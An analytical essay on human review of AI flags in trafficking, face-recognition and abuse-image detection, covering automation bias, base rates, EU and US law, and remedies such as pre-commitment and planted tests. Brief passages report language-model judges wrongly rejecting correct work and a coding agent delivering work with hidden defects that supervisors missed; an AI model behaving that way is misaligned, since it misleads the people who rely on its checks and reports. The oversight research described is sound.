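To improve, reviewers need to find out which of their decisions were wrong. White and colleagues cite experiments in which feedback made people better at matching faces, and suggest that examiners may have learned from feedback from their co-workers. Passport staff who make 60 checks a day make about 13,000 a year, and if nobody tells them which ones they got wrong, they can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

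Most reviewers of crime flags seldom learn whether they were right. A bank analyst who reports an innocent customer will probably hear nothing more about it, since the customer doesn't know about the report and the police seldom explain why they didn't pursue it. An analyst who clears a trafficker may not hear about that either. The feedback that does arrive is mostly about correct reports, because one that leads to an arrest becomes a success story at the office, while the wrong ones stay unmentioned in a police database. After a few years, an analyst could sincerely believe that most of their reports were right.

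Some mistakes become known, and reviewers can expect much worse consequences for dismissing a correct flag than for confirming a wrong one. If a woman is found dead after an analyst dismissed a flag about her, journalists will ask who dismissed it. A customer who loses an account over a wrong flag is more likely to get a form letter than an inquiry into who confirmed it.

The threshold rule shows how strong this pressure could be when the reviewer's own interests are included. If a reviewer expects 50 times as much trouble from a missed victim as from a wrong accusation, it is in their interest to confirm any flag with more than about a 2% chance of being right. Every flag in the worked example starts at 8%. To reject one safely, the reviewer would need evidence at least 4.5 times as likely to turn up if the person is innocent as if the case is real, and such evidence is hard to find. Even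 with perfect judgement and no automation bias, the reviewer would therefore still confirm most of the wrong flags.

There is little experimental evidence on blame. Mueller and colleagues note that people generally aim for the best pay-off rather than the highest accuracy, and mention an attempt by Stabile and colleagues to vary the pay-offs in face matching. They doubt that cash or virtual tickets can imitate the pressure on a border officer, and the same doubt applies to the pressure on a child abuse investigator. The factor of 50 above is invented, and I would not be surprised if the real factor varied enormously between a bank and a school.

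### Why a second reviewer may add little

One remedy is to have a second person check the first reviewer's decisions. If the two made unrelated mistakes, a second reviewer who also rejected 80% of the wrong flags would reduce the number of innocent cases confirmed as real from 1,998 to about 400. They would also wrongly reject 81 more real cases, leaving 729, and precision would rise from 29% to 65%.

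But one trained reviewer has already wrongly confirmed each of the 1,998 cases. In the National Institute of Justice study, "new in town" pointed away from trafficking. If both reviewers learned to treat it as a warning sign, both will confirm the flag on an independent worker who travels. Suppose the second reviewer relies on the same cues and rejects only one in ten of the remaining wrong flags. That leaves 1,798 innocent cases, and even if the second reviewer rejects no real cases, precision rises only to 31%.

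Face comparisons provide some evidence that people make the same errors. When Mueller and colleagues asked separate groups to rate the same pairs of faces, the groups' average ratings correlated at about 0.9, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Two individuals would agree less, because averaging removes personal quirks, but certain pairs of strangers look alike to nearly everybody. The software's scores were less closely related to human ratings, with correlations of about 0.5 for matching pairs and 0.3 to 0.4 for nonmatching pairs, of which there were only 16. This supports having one person check the machine, since their mistakes differ from its mistakes, but gives less support to adding a second person.

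A second reviewer who knows what the first decided is in an even weaker position. In Howard's experiment, a label that supposedly came from a human changed the rate of false matches by 8.3 percentage points, almost as much as a computer's label did (8.7 points). Yet 18% of those asked said they did not trust other people to identify a face, while only 8% distrusted computers. Howard and colleagues also cite research in which pairs who decided together did better than people working alone, but worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

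### Correct flags that reviewers reject

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. *Trusting the Tool*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, summarises the research on how people use automated aids. It distinguishes over-reliance from disuse, in which people ignore an aid, and names false alarms as a frequent cause of disuse. In the worked example there are eleven false alarms for each real case, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 92% of the time but would miss every real case the system had flagged.

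The same person can make both mistakes. Hua's participants accepted some of the system's errors and also overruled it when it was right. With its help, their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have reached 92.3% by always agreeing with it. In Mueller's experiments, the software got every pair right, and the researchers had told participants that it was over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests, but no participant got every pair right.

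If a reviewer in the worked example rejected 70% of all flags at random, the reviewer would appear to be scrutinizing them closely. But the precision of the remaining flags would still be 8%, and the reviewer would have discarded 630 of the 900 real cases.

### Whether explanations help

Many proposals, including those of the experts in the Oxford and Nottingham interviews, are for software that explains its flags, in the hope that a reviewer who sees a bad reason will reject the flag. The experiments so far are mostly disappointing. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues. In that study, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

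*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest comparison, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. This is consistent with Mueller's finding that similarity scores changed people's bias but not their ability to tell faces apart.

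Explanations can help in some cases and do harm in others even when their average effect is zero. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. I think that condition is the important one for crime flags. If software explains that the same phone number appears in two adverts, a reviewer can confirm this in seconds. The hard part is judging whether the shared number indicates coercion, and the explanation makes that no easier. The reviewer may still become more confident because the part they could check was true.

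Explanations can also make a reviewer reject correct work, at least if the reviewer is an AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by language models that checked other systems' work on compliance tasks. The evidence of any error was always visible. Long accounts of how the work had been done did not make the models miss errors, but they did lead some models to confidently reject correct work. People may react differently, but an organisation that replaces its second reviewer with a language model should test for both failures.

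### People and AI together compared with either alone

Vaccaro and colleagues used the 106 experiments to test whether a person with an AI does better than the person alone, and better than whichever of the two does better alone. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

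| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks where people choose between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI usually helps people, but adding a person to an AI that is already better at the task tends to make the result worse. One set of experiments tested two tasks using the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate at each. In telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The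 results varied greatly between experiments, and much of that variation remains unexplained.

Whether this justifies removing reviewers depends on how many of the flags are wrong. Consider a reviewer who keeps 90% of correct flags and rejects 80% of wrong ones. In the trafficking example, acting on every flag means 9,990 mistakes. With the reviewer there are 2,088, including the 90 real cases they reject. On Western Australia's 292 alerts, the same reviewer would cut the wrong alerts acted on from nine to two but discard 28 correct ones, raising total mistakes from nine to 30. Even then, review could be worthwhile if stopping an innocent person is sufficiently worse than missing a wanted one.

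More recent trials with doctors fit the pattern. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care than physicians without it, but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone in either trial.

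GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are considerably stronger. If they outperform reviewers on more tasks, Vaccaro's pattern suggests that human review will more often lower overall accuracy. I hesitate to apply that to trafficking, where there is rarely an agreed answer to show whether a language model or an experienced caseworker is more accurate.

### How review can lead to more flags

Lowering the threshold seems to do little harm if a designer expects a reviewer to catch the false positives. The software finds a few more real cases, and the reviewer is left to clear the extra innocent people it flags. The table adds the same reviewer to each of the three thresholds from the first section. It also shows how long the reviewer could spend on each flag if the agency never paid for more than the original 1,815 hours.

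| Threshold | Flags | Minutes per flag | Real cases confirmed | Innocent cases confirmed if 80% of wrong flags are rejected | If 50% are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,599 | 68 | 540 | 200 | 500 |
| Middle | 10,890 | 10 | 810 | 1,998 | 4,995 |
| Low | 50,930 | 2 | 882 | 9,990 | 24,975 |

At the low threshold, a reviewer who rejects 80% of the wrong flags still confirms 9,990 innocent cases. The middle threshold produces the same number with no review, and finds 900 real cases instead of 882. By lowering the threshold, the designer has cancelled the whole benefit of review. In practice the result would probably be worse, because reviewers can't check an advert as well in two minutes as in ten. If the rejection rate fell to 50%, the low threshold with review would leave two and a half times as many innocent people wrongly identified as the middle threshold without review.

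Few designers publish their thresholds or their reasons, so it's hard to say how often they do this. Amazon's "over-inclusive threshold" for training data and the Tyndall base's alerts for anything remotely like a gun rely on people to sort out the results.

White and colleagues explain that face search software shows people a list of candidates because its matches are uncertain. The passport system in their test returned the eight closest faces for every applicant, however poor the resemblance. They cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. If each fraud had one matching photograph in the database and the software always found it, an officer would see one real match for every 3,200 faces.

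## What the law requires of human review

Michigan now requires a person to review every accusation of unemployment fraud, and many other governments require agencies to involve a person before acting on an AI flag. Some rules require only that a person take part in the decision, while others forbid police to act until they have evidence from a source other than the software.

### Decisions based "solely" on automation

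The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Freezing a customer's account would almost certainly qualify. An organisation may still let software decide if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if a law authorises it. The person must then be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human look at it.

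Regulators treat a decision as "solely" automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, although the word read literally would let one click by an employee take a decision outside the article. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes EU guidance that human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Britain's regulator says the rule still applies to a decision that somebody has "rubber-stamped". Both regulators also expect the reviewer to weigh the software's output alongside all the other available information. A British act of 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement.

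The leading ruling is *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

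The court rejected this division of labour. Banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The court held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision, which is unlawful unless an exception applies. Otherwise nobody would owe OQ an explanation. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Fargo makes a similar argument in the Lipps case, that other agencies ran the face searches.

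Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the banks made no difference because they followed the score almost every time. The ruling is a little narrower than that, since it concerned the agency's score and did not decide whether a bank employee who always follows the score is really making a decision. It still matters to companies that sell trafficking scores to banks, because a court could treat a company's flag as the decision if the banks' analysts close nearly every account it flags. Where a bank runs its own software, the issue is instead whether the analyst's part in the decision is meaningful.

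Neither the GDPR nor the ruling sets a percentage at which reviewers' agreement with the software becomes rubber-stamping. The court considered what happened after a bad score, which suggests that the relevant figure is the share of flags that reviewers confirm. A bank would therefore have to leave out customers whom its software never flagged.

Even that share means little without knowing how many of the flags are correct. About 97% of the alerts in Western Australia's trial were right, so a perfect reviewer would have confirmed about 97% of them. In the first worked example, only 8% of the 10,890 flags are right, and a reviewer who confirmed 95% of the flags would be acting on more than 9,400 innocent cases. A court would therefore need to know the precision of the flags to tell whether a reviewer's habit of agreeing was harmless or disastrous.

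The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, which include data about a person's sex life. Software may not make decisions based on such data unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A bank whose software closed accounts because the payments suggested sex work would probably need to meet this test too.

Police and prosecutors come under a separate EU directive from 2016. Its Article 11 forbids solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. There is no exception for consent. But an arrest nearly always involves several people. In Robert Dillon's case a sergeant, an officer, prosecutors and a judge all took part, so someone in his position in the EU would have trouble arguing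 that the decision was solely automated. They could cite SCHUFA, but that ruling interpreted the GDPR, and it is uncertain whether courts would apply it to the police directive.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of the systems it classifies as high-risk, and it describes what reviewers need. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that supplies such a system to enable reviewers to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to choose reviewers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

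Fargo admits that it gave its officers no training in face recognition, which would have broken this rule even before any arrest. But it is much easier for an agency to comply by training its staff than to make them accurate. The articles give reviewers the power to override the software, but they don't require anyone to measure how well reviewers use that power, and they set no minimum time for reviewing each flag. A warning about automation bias on the login screen might satisfy the duty to keep reviewers aware of it, even though awareness alone doesn't ensure that they resist it.

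The act's list of high-risk uses includes police tools that assess whether someone is likely to commit a crime or become the victim of one, so software that screens adverts for police would probably count. Payment monitoring at banks is less likely to count, because the list covers credit scoring but exempts tools that detect financial fraud.

Face matching is subject to a stricter rule. Nobody may act on an identification by a remote biometric system, such as a street camera that compares passers-by with a list, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A casino like the one in Reno would need two trained people to confirm each match. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which can jail or deport people, from the two-person requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

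The rule is also weaker than it first appears, because a recital (an explanatory note at the front of the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Both could compare the same two photographs and mistake the same resemblance for a match.

Article 26 sets separate conditions for searches of recorded footage, the kind that led to most of the known wrongful arrests in America. Police need authorisation from a judge or a similar authority within 48 hours, unless the search is for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on objective facts linked to the offence. That exception fits Dillon's case fairly well, but two other conditions would have helped him more. Police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match, and they must record every search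 in the case file, so an officer could not easily hide one.

### Predicting crime from a profile

The AI Act bans systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not apply when the software supports a human assessment that already rests on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to a crime. An officer who already has a witness statement may use a risk score alongside it, but agreeing with a score after looking at the same profile adds no facts. Under official guidelines, anything besides the profile must be real, substantial and meaningful.

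The ban can also apply to private companies. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a bank that profiles its customers for money laundering because EU law requires it to. The ban does not cover predictions about places, such as which streets will have burglaries, or about administrative offences. It may also not cover a detector that checks adverts for signs of trafficking already under way, since the detector isn't predicting a future crime.

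Human assessment makes some profiling lawful without making the profile accurate. The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, and the justice ministry told the service to fix the tool or stop using it. A probation officer who sees one offender at a time could hardly have discovered that error rate.

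### The delay until 2027 and 2028

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the duties for police systems would have begun.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
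| Ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as policing, including the two-person check | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Older systems in private hands may never have to comply. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design. The company can keep selling new units of the same model. A face matcher that a casino buys in 2029 could therefore be exempt if the first unit went on sale in 2027. Police who use the same model have until August 2030 to comply.

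### Evidence besides the match

Detroit police have had stricter rules than these since 2024. They arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a wrong face match, and he sued. Under the settlement, according to Eurasia Review, detectives may not put someone in a line-up based on a face match alone. Even if a witness then picks the person the software suggested, the match and the pick together are not enough to ask for an arrest warrant. Detectives need independent, reliable evidence, which they must document, and a supervisor must review the case.

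This addresses the problem of the witness who repeats the software's mistake. Green reports that Detroit's police chief admitted the city's system was wrong 96% of the time. If a match has a 4% chance of being right, raising that to 75% would take evidence 72 times as likely to turn up if the suspect is guilty as if the suspect is innocent. In the earlier invented example, a witness's pick after a face search was only 1.2 times as likely, which would raise the chance from 4% to about 5%. Payment records that put the suspect in the shop could raise it far more.

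Jacksonville's cases against Dillon and Jalil Richardson rested mainly on a facial recognition match and a line-up, so Detroit's rules would probably have stopped both cases. Those rules bind only Detroit, and a federal court can enforce the settlement for only four years.

Washington's 2020 law requires "meaningful human review" of important government decisions that use face recognition. The reviewers must be trained and have authority to change the decision. The law also bars using a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland, whose warrant put Kimberlee Williams in jail in 2021, has had a similar law since October 2024, which requires additional evidence that police obtained independently. How much these laws protect suspects depends largely on whether a judge would accept a witness's pick from a line-up as independent evidence. Detroit's settlement resolves that question expressly,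 but a rule that only bars a match as the "sole basis" lets a detective argue that a match and a witness are two pieces of evidence.

Western Australia's policy says that an alert alone gives officers no grounds to arrest anyone or use any other police power. They must first confirm that the person they have stopped is the person on the list. This is easier than what Detroit requires, because a driving licence can show who someone is but not whether they robbed a shop. The lighter requirement is reasonable because police already have a reason to look for the people on the list. The rule also lets officers approach someone and ask questions.

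### Files that no employee has opened

American constitutional law affects the review of child abuse images differently. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by companies. Police therefore don't need a warrant to look again at something a private company has already looked at. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court had to decide whether a software scan counts as looking.

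Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments with images that its employees had classified as child abuse. Google reported Wilson's files to NCMEC, which passed them on, and nobody at either organization opened them first. An officer in San Diego then viewed them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

The court, which covers California and other western states, held that the officer should have had a warrant first. Google's report had given him little more than a category label, and he learned exactly what the files showed only by opening them. A Google employee had once seen matching pictures, but the court held that this made no difference because no employee had seen Wilson's. Two other federal appeals courts had already ruled the opposite way, in 2018 and 2020, and allowed police to open matched files without a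 warrant. They reasoned that a hash match makes the contents virtually certain, so the officer learns almost nothing new.

*Wilson* doesn't require companies to review files, but it gives police a reason to prefer companies that do. Police can open a file without a warrant if an employee has already viewed it; otherwise a judge must approve the search. An employee who opens an innocent user's file can see that it is a meme or a picture for a doctor, but a judge who receives only a report of a match has to trust the software. That trust is reasonable for a close match with a known image, but much less so for a classifier's guess about a new picture or for a loose match like the ones that produced Amazon's 99.6% of false positives.

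### Ben Green's criticism

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance. Twenty restrict decisions made entirely by algorithms, fourteen emphasise the reviewer's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. In his view, nearly all of them assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, which most research on automation bias contradicts. A right to human review after the decision doesn't help much either, because people have to know about the right and request the review, and by then they have already been harmed.

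His second, more serious criticism is that if reviewers can't provide the protection a policy promises, the promise makes it easier to adopt a bad system. He cites *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use the COMPAS risk tool in sentencing because they were free to disagree with it. The court then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it then has to be good enough to do so.

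Human review also gives managers someone to blame. After Robert Williams's arrest, the companies behind Detroit's system blamed its users, and the police chief said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green accepts that they could have investigated more carefully. But it was the chief and the vendors, not the detective, who had chosen to use a system with low accuracy on Black faces in a mostly Black city.

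### The case for the rules

Review can be worth having even if reviewers are poor at it. In the first worked example, a reviewer with strong automation bias who rejects only half of the wrong flags still spares 4,995 innocent cases. Green would reply that no one should use a detector that makes 9,990 such mistakes. That is a fair answer if the agency would give up the detector, but an agency that kept the detector and dropped the reviewer would do more harm.

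The rules also differ in how much skill they assume reviewers have. Green's evidence counts most heavily against rules that give a reviewer a score and the freedom to disagree with it. Detroit's rule doesn't require detectives to be good at spotting false matches, because even one who fully believes a match must find something else that connects the suspect to the crime. The GDPR's right to give one's own side of the story works in a similar way. A claimant in Michigan could supply the weekly wages that the computer lacked, and the investigator needed no special skill to use them. But this right does little for a bank customer who never learns of a report.

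Another argument for the rules is that they create duties a court can enforce. Someone wrongly arrested has a stronger case if they can show that the police trained nobody, kept no record of the search or ignored a required check than if they can only say that an officer used poor judgement. Green himself calls it an open question how much oversight could improve with better design and training.

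There is little evidence on whether organisations obey such rules, and most of it is discouraging. The Jacksonville arrests, the police records that The Washington Post checked and the doubts about Michigan's fraud reviews all suggest that written safeguards do not always work. But these examples come from places where something went wrong or a journalist investigated, so they can't show how common violations are.

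Detroit's settlement should produce better information because it required the police to audit past cases in which face recognition helped obtain an arrest warrant. The AI Act will require European police to report each year on their searches of recorded footage. But they may combine several deployments in one report and leave out sensitive operational data, and Article 26 does not require them to count false matches.

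## Ways to make review catch more errors, and the alternatives

Reviewers who are trained and authorized to override the software can still confirm most of its wrong flags. Each measure in the table addresses one cause of this. Few have been tested in the field, and most of the evidence comes from areas other than trafficking detection.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgement before seeing the score | The score sways the reviewer | Experiments |
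| Requiring evidence that stands without the flag | Police treat a match or score as proof | In force for Detroit police |
| A second reviewer who works separately | One person's slip or bias | Proposed; EU law will require two people for some face matches |
| Planted false alerts | Reviewers rarely meet errors or hear about their own | Airports and a crime laboratory plant other kinds of test |
| A cap on flags | Hurry and fatigue | Proposed |
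| Published counts of overturned flags | Nobody knows the error rate | Michigan published its reversals years later |
| Notice and appeal | The reviewer lacks facts that the flagged person has | In use for Michigan benefit claims |
| Milder actions when certainty is low | A mistake does too much harm | In use at an American child protection agency |

### Judging the case before seeing the score

A reviewer who writes down an opinion before seeing the software's score can then compare the two, and an auditor can later see who changed their mind. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which lists ways to keep people attentive when they supervise software, calls this pre-commitment.

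*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on judgments of guilt. In the study, 150 lay people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also rated each defendant, and its rating in the third case contradicted the statements. About half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the others saw the rating first.

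| Correct verdicts when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict, with the AI's rating off the screen | 66% | 37% |
| Verdict when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |

Judging first helped a great deal until people saw the AI's wrong rating, after which most of the advantage disappeared. The remaining gap was not statistically significant. Of the 74 people who judged first, 32 ended up right and only ten agreed with the AI, so the other 32 must have settled on "medium". An officer who moves from "no" to "maybe" hasn't accepted the flag, but may still think a visit is worthwhile. In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer statements, 31% of those who judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30% of the others.

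Experts may stick more firmly to their first opinion. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays of dogs with an AI tool. Those who had to give a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took no longer to finish. Where most flags are wrong, as in the first worked example, a more stubborn reviewer would spare many innocent people. Where most are right, as in Western Australia, most of the matches that reviewer discarded would be correct.

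Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which making people commit to a judgement, or withholding information from them, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three measures meant to make people think harder failed in a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and *Who Does What?* cites work in which such measures made automation bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often find the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome, so reviewers may also resist them.

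Reviewers may also be more easily swayed when the AI recommends acting, as a flag does. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 420 primary care doctors a description of a patient. The doctors were more likely to change their first decision when an AI tool's advice contradicted it, especially if the advice was to treat.

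Even with the score hidden, reviewers know the software flagged every advert they see, because they are sent only flagged ones. An agency could mix in adverts the software didn't flag. In the first worked example, adding one of these for every flag would double the 1,815 hours of work and find about one of the 100 missed cases. The agency would also have to keep anyone from acting on a reviewer's mistaken suspicion about a woman whose advert the software hadn't flagged.

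### Evidence that stands without the flag

Eurasia Review's piece proposed taking the software's suggestion out of a file and seeing what evidence is left. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives a reason to do this. In an experiment with 290 participants, it compared a system that recommended answers with one that had people work from hypotheses. Both groups performed equally well overall, but recommendations led people to accept weaker evidence and changed which errors they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

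The software's flag may lower a detective's standards, so that they sincerely find the rest of the file convincing. Asking the same detective afterwards to disregard the flag may not restore those standards. A colleague who has never seen the flag can better judge the rest of the file.

Reviewers also need evidence that could show the flag is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a software agent that programmed on their behalf and sometimes produced work with hidden defects. When they missed the defects, they were often still highly confident, because they had run generic checks that did not reveal them. The equivalent for a trafficking flag is confirming that the phone number works and the advert is recent, which would both be true whether or not anyone was coercing the woman. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes asking reviewers "what evidence would change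 your mind?" at important moments, which might direct them to a more useful check.

*MULTI-CASE* shows investigators the source of each piece of information, so they could identify which items came from the flag itself. For example, if a detector links a woman to a suspected trafficker and another program then lists him as her "known associate", the file appears to contain two pieces of evidence. Both depend on the flag, so neither counts as evidence if the flag is wrong.

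The argument for Detroit's rule is based on a judgement about known arrests, and a count of wrongful arrests before and after the rule would be better evidence. The rule takes up detectives' time and loses some cases, because an offender may go free when a correct match is the only evidence the police have.

### A second reviewer who starts afresh

A second reviewer adds little if they rely on the same warning signs as the first or know what the first one decided. An agency can withhold the first decision and give the second reviewer different material, such as police and charity records without the advert. It can also send the second reviewer only the flags that the first confirmed, since these lead to action. In the worked example, that would mean checking 2,808 flags, which would take 468 hours at ten minutes each, about a quarter of the time needed to check every flag again.

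Some agencies require a second person's approval to override the software, but not to agree with it. Officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues report that a second person must approve any change an official makes to the tool's rating. Allegheny County requires a supervisor's approval to override its highest risk scores. These rules make agreeing with the software easier than overriding it. If most flags are wrong, it would make more sense to require the extra approval to confirm a flag.

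The second review also has to be compulsory. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. A measure that makes people rely less on the software may also make them less willing to consult each other.

### Planted test cases

Airport screeners see so few weapons that many countries require software that inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says that screeners who spot a planted threat learn at once that it was a test. Those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. But Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some of the pictures look unrealistic, which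 could make the tests less effective.

The Houston Forensic Science Center is a crime laboratory that emerged from what *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls a notorious failure of justice. It tests its staff by mixing mock cases into the work of six sections, including firearms and fingerprints, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019). The examiners don't know which cases are tests. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that people may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so ordinary proficiency tests may overstate their accuracy.

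Airports plant fake threats so that screeners miss fewer real ones. A trafficking unit that planted only made-up victims would probably teach its reviewers to confirm more flags. To protect innocent people, it would have to plant false positives, such as a face-match alert that pairs two different people or a made-up advert by an independent sex worker.

Planted errors would also help measure how many errors reviewers catch. Western Australia's trial produced only nine wrong alerts, too few to judge its officers. If the force planted 100 and officers caught 80, it could estimate that they catch roughly 72% to 88% of errors like these. It would have to withdraw each planted alert before anyone stopped a passer-by because of it. A reviewer also could not ring an invented sex worker or look up her past unless the unit invented those records too.

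Staff may reasonably dislike such tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results for other purposes. It suggests giving reviewers who miss tests a break, different work or retraining.

### Fewer flags, and published errors

A cap would limit the number of flags to what reviewers have time to check properly. Suppose an agency can pay for 533 hours of review. At the middle threshold in the first section, each of the 10,890 flags would get less than three minutes. At the high threshold, each of the 1,599 flags would get 20 minutes, but the software would find 300 fewer real cases. A field test would be needed to measure how much better reviewers do with the extra time.

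An overloaded agency that doesn't plan a cap on its workload may end up with an arbitrary one. The American police units that declined Meta's tips limited their workload with no way of knowing which children's cases they were turning away.

An agency can't set a sensible cap without knowing how often its reviewers are wrong. It could investigate a random sample of confirmed flags in depth and publish the result. In the worked example, where 29% of the 2,808 confirmed flags are correct, a sample of 200 would estimate that share to within about six percentage points. Some cases would stay unresolved, as they did in the National Institute of Justice study, and the agency should report those separately.

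Override rates are easier to publish but harder to interpret. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% covers all ratings, and officials may have good reason to agree with most of the low ones, so it is not clear evidence of rubber-stamping. The override rate for prisoners rated high-risk would be more useful.

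A published rate can also become a target. If managers reward overrides, reviewers can produce them by rejecting flags at random. Moyo and colleagues recommend that audits examine how often false positives occur and what kinds of situation lead to them. Michigan's review, for example, identified the averaged wages as a cause. A rate alone would have shown that the findings were unreliable but not how to fix them.

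### Notice, appeal and milder responses

Notifying people and letting them appeal can bring in facts that the software never had, as it did in Michigan's unemployment cases. An appeal is less useful if the same organisation looks at the same material again, as Mark's failed appeal to Google suggests.

If immediate notice would warn a real trafficker, an agency could wait to tell people until it had closed the case. Secrecy laws might have to change before agencies could do this for bank reports. Late notice would not return months of lost income, but it would let people correct a record before another agency used it.

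Milder actions reduce the harm from mistakes that nobody catches. Grimon and Mills's trial tested a risk score, so it can't show how much the milder options open to the child protection teams contributed to the fall in injuries.

### One advert from flag to decision

In an invented case in England, Ana and Bea are friends who sell sex independently and travel together. They answer each other's calls, so both adverts have the same phone number, and Ana's says she is new in town. Police software gives Ana a high score because of the shared number and the phrase. A cap on the number of flags doesn't help her, because it removes the lowest scores first.

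The first reviewer records an opinion before seeing the score. They have learned that shared numbers and travel are warning signs, so they write "probably trafficking", and the score then matches their opinion. This may make matters worse, since Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. A second reviewer with the same training, looking at the same advert, would probably confirm the flag too.

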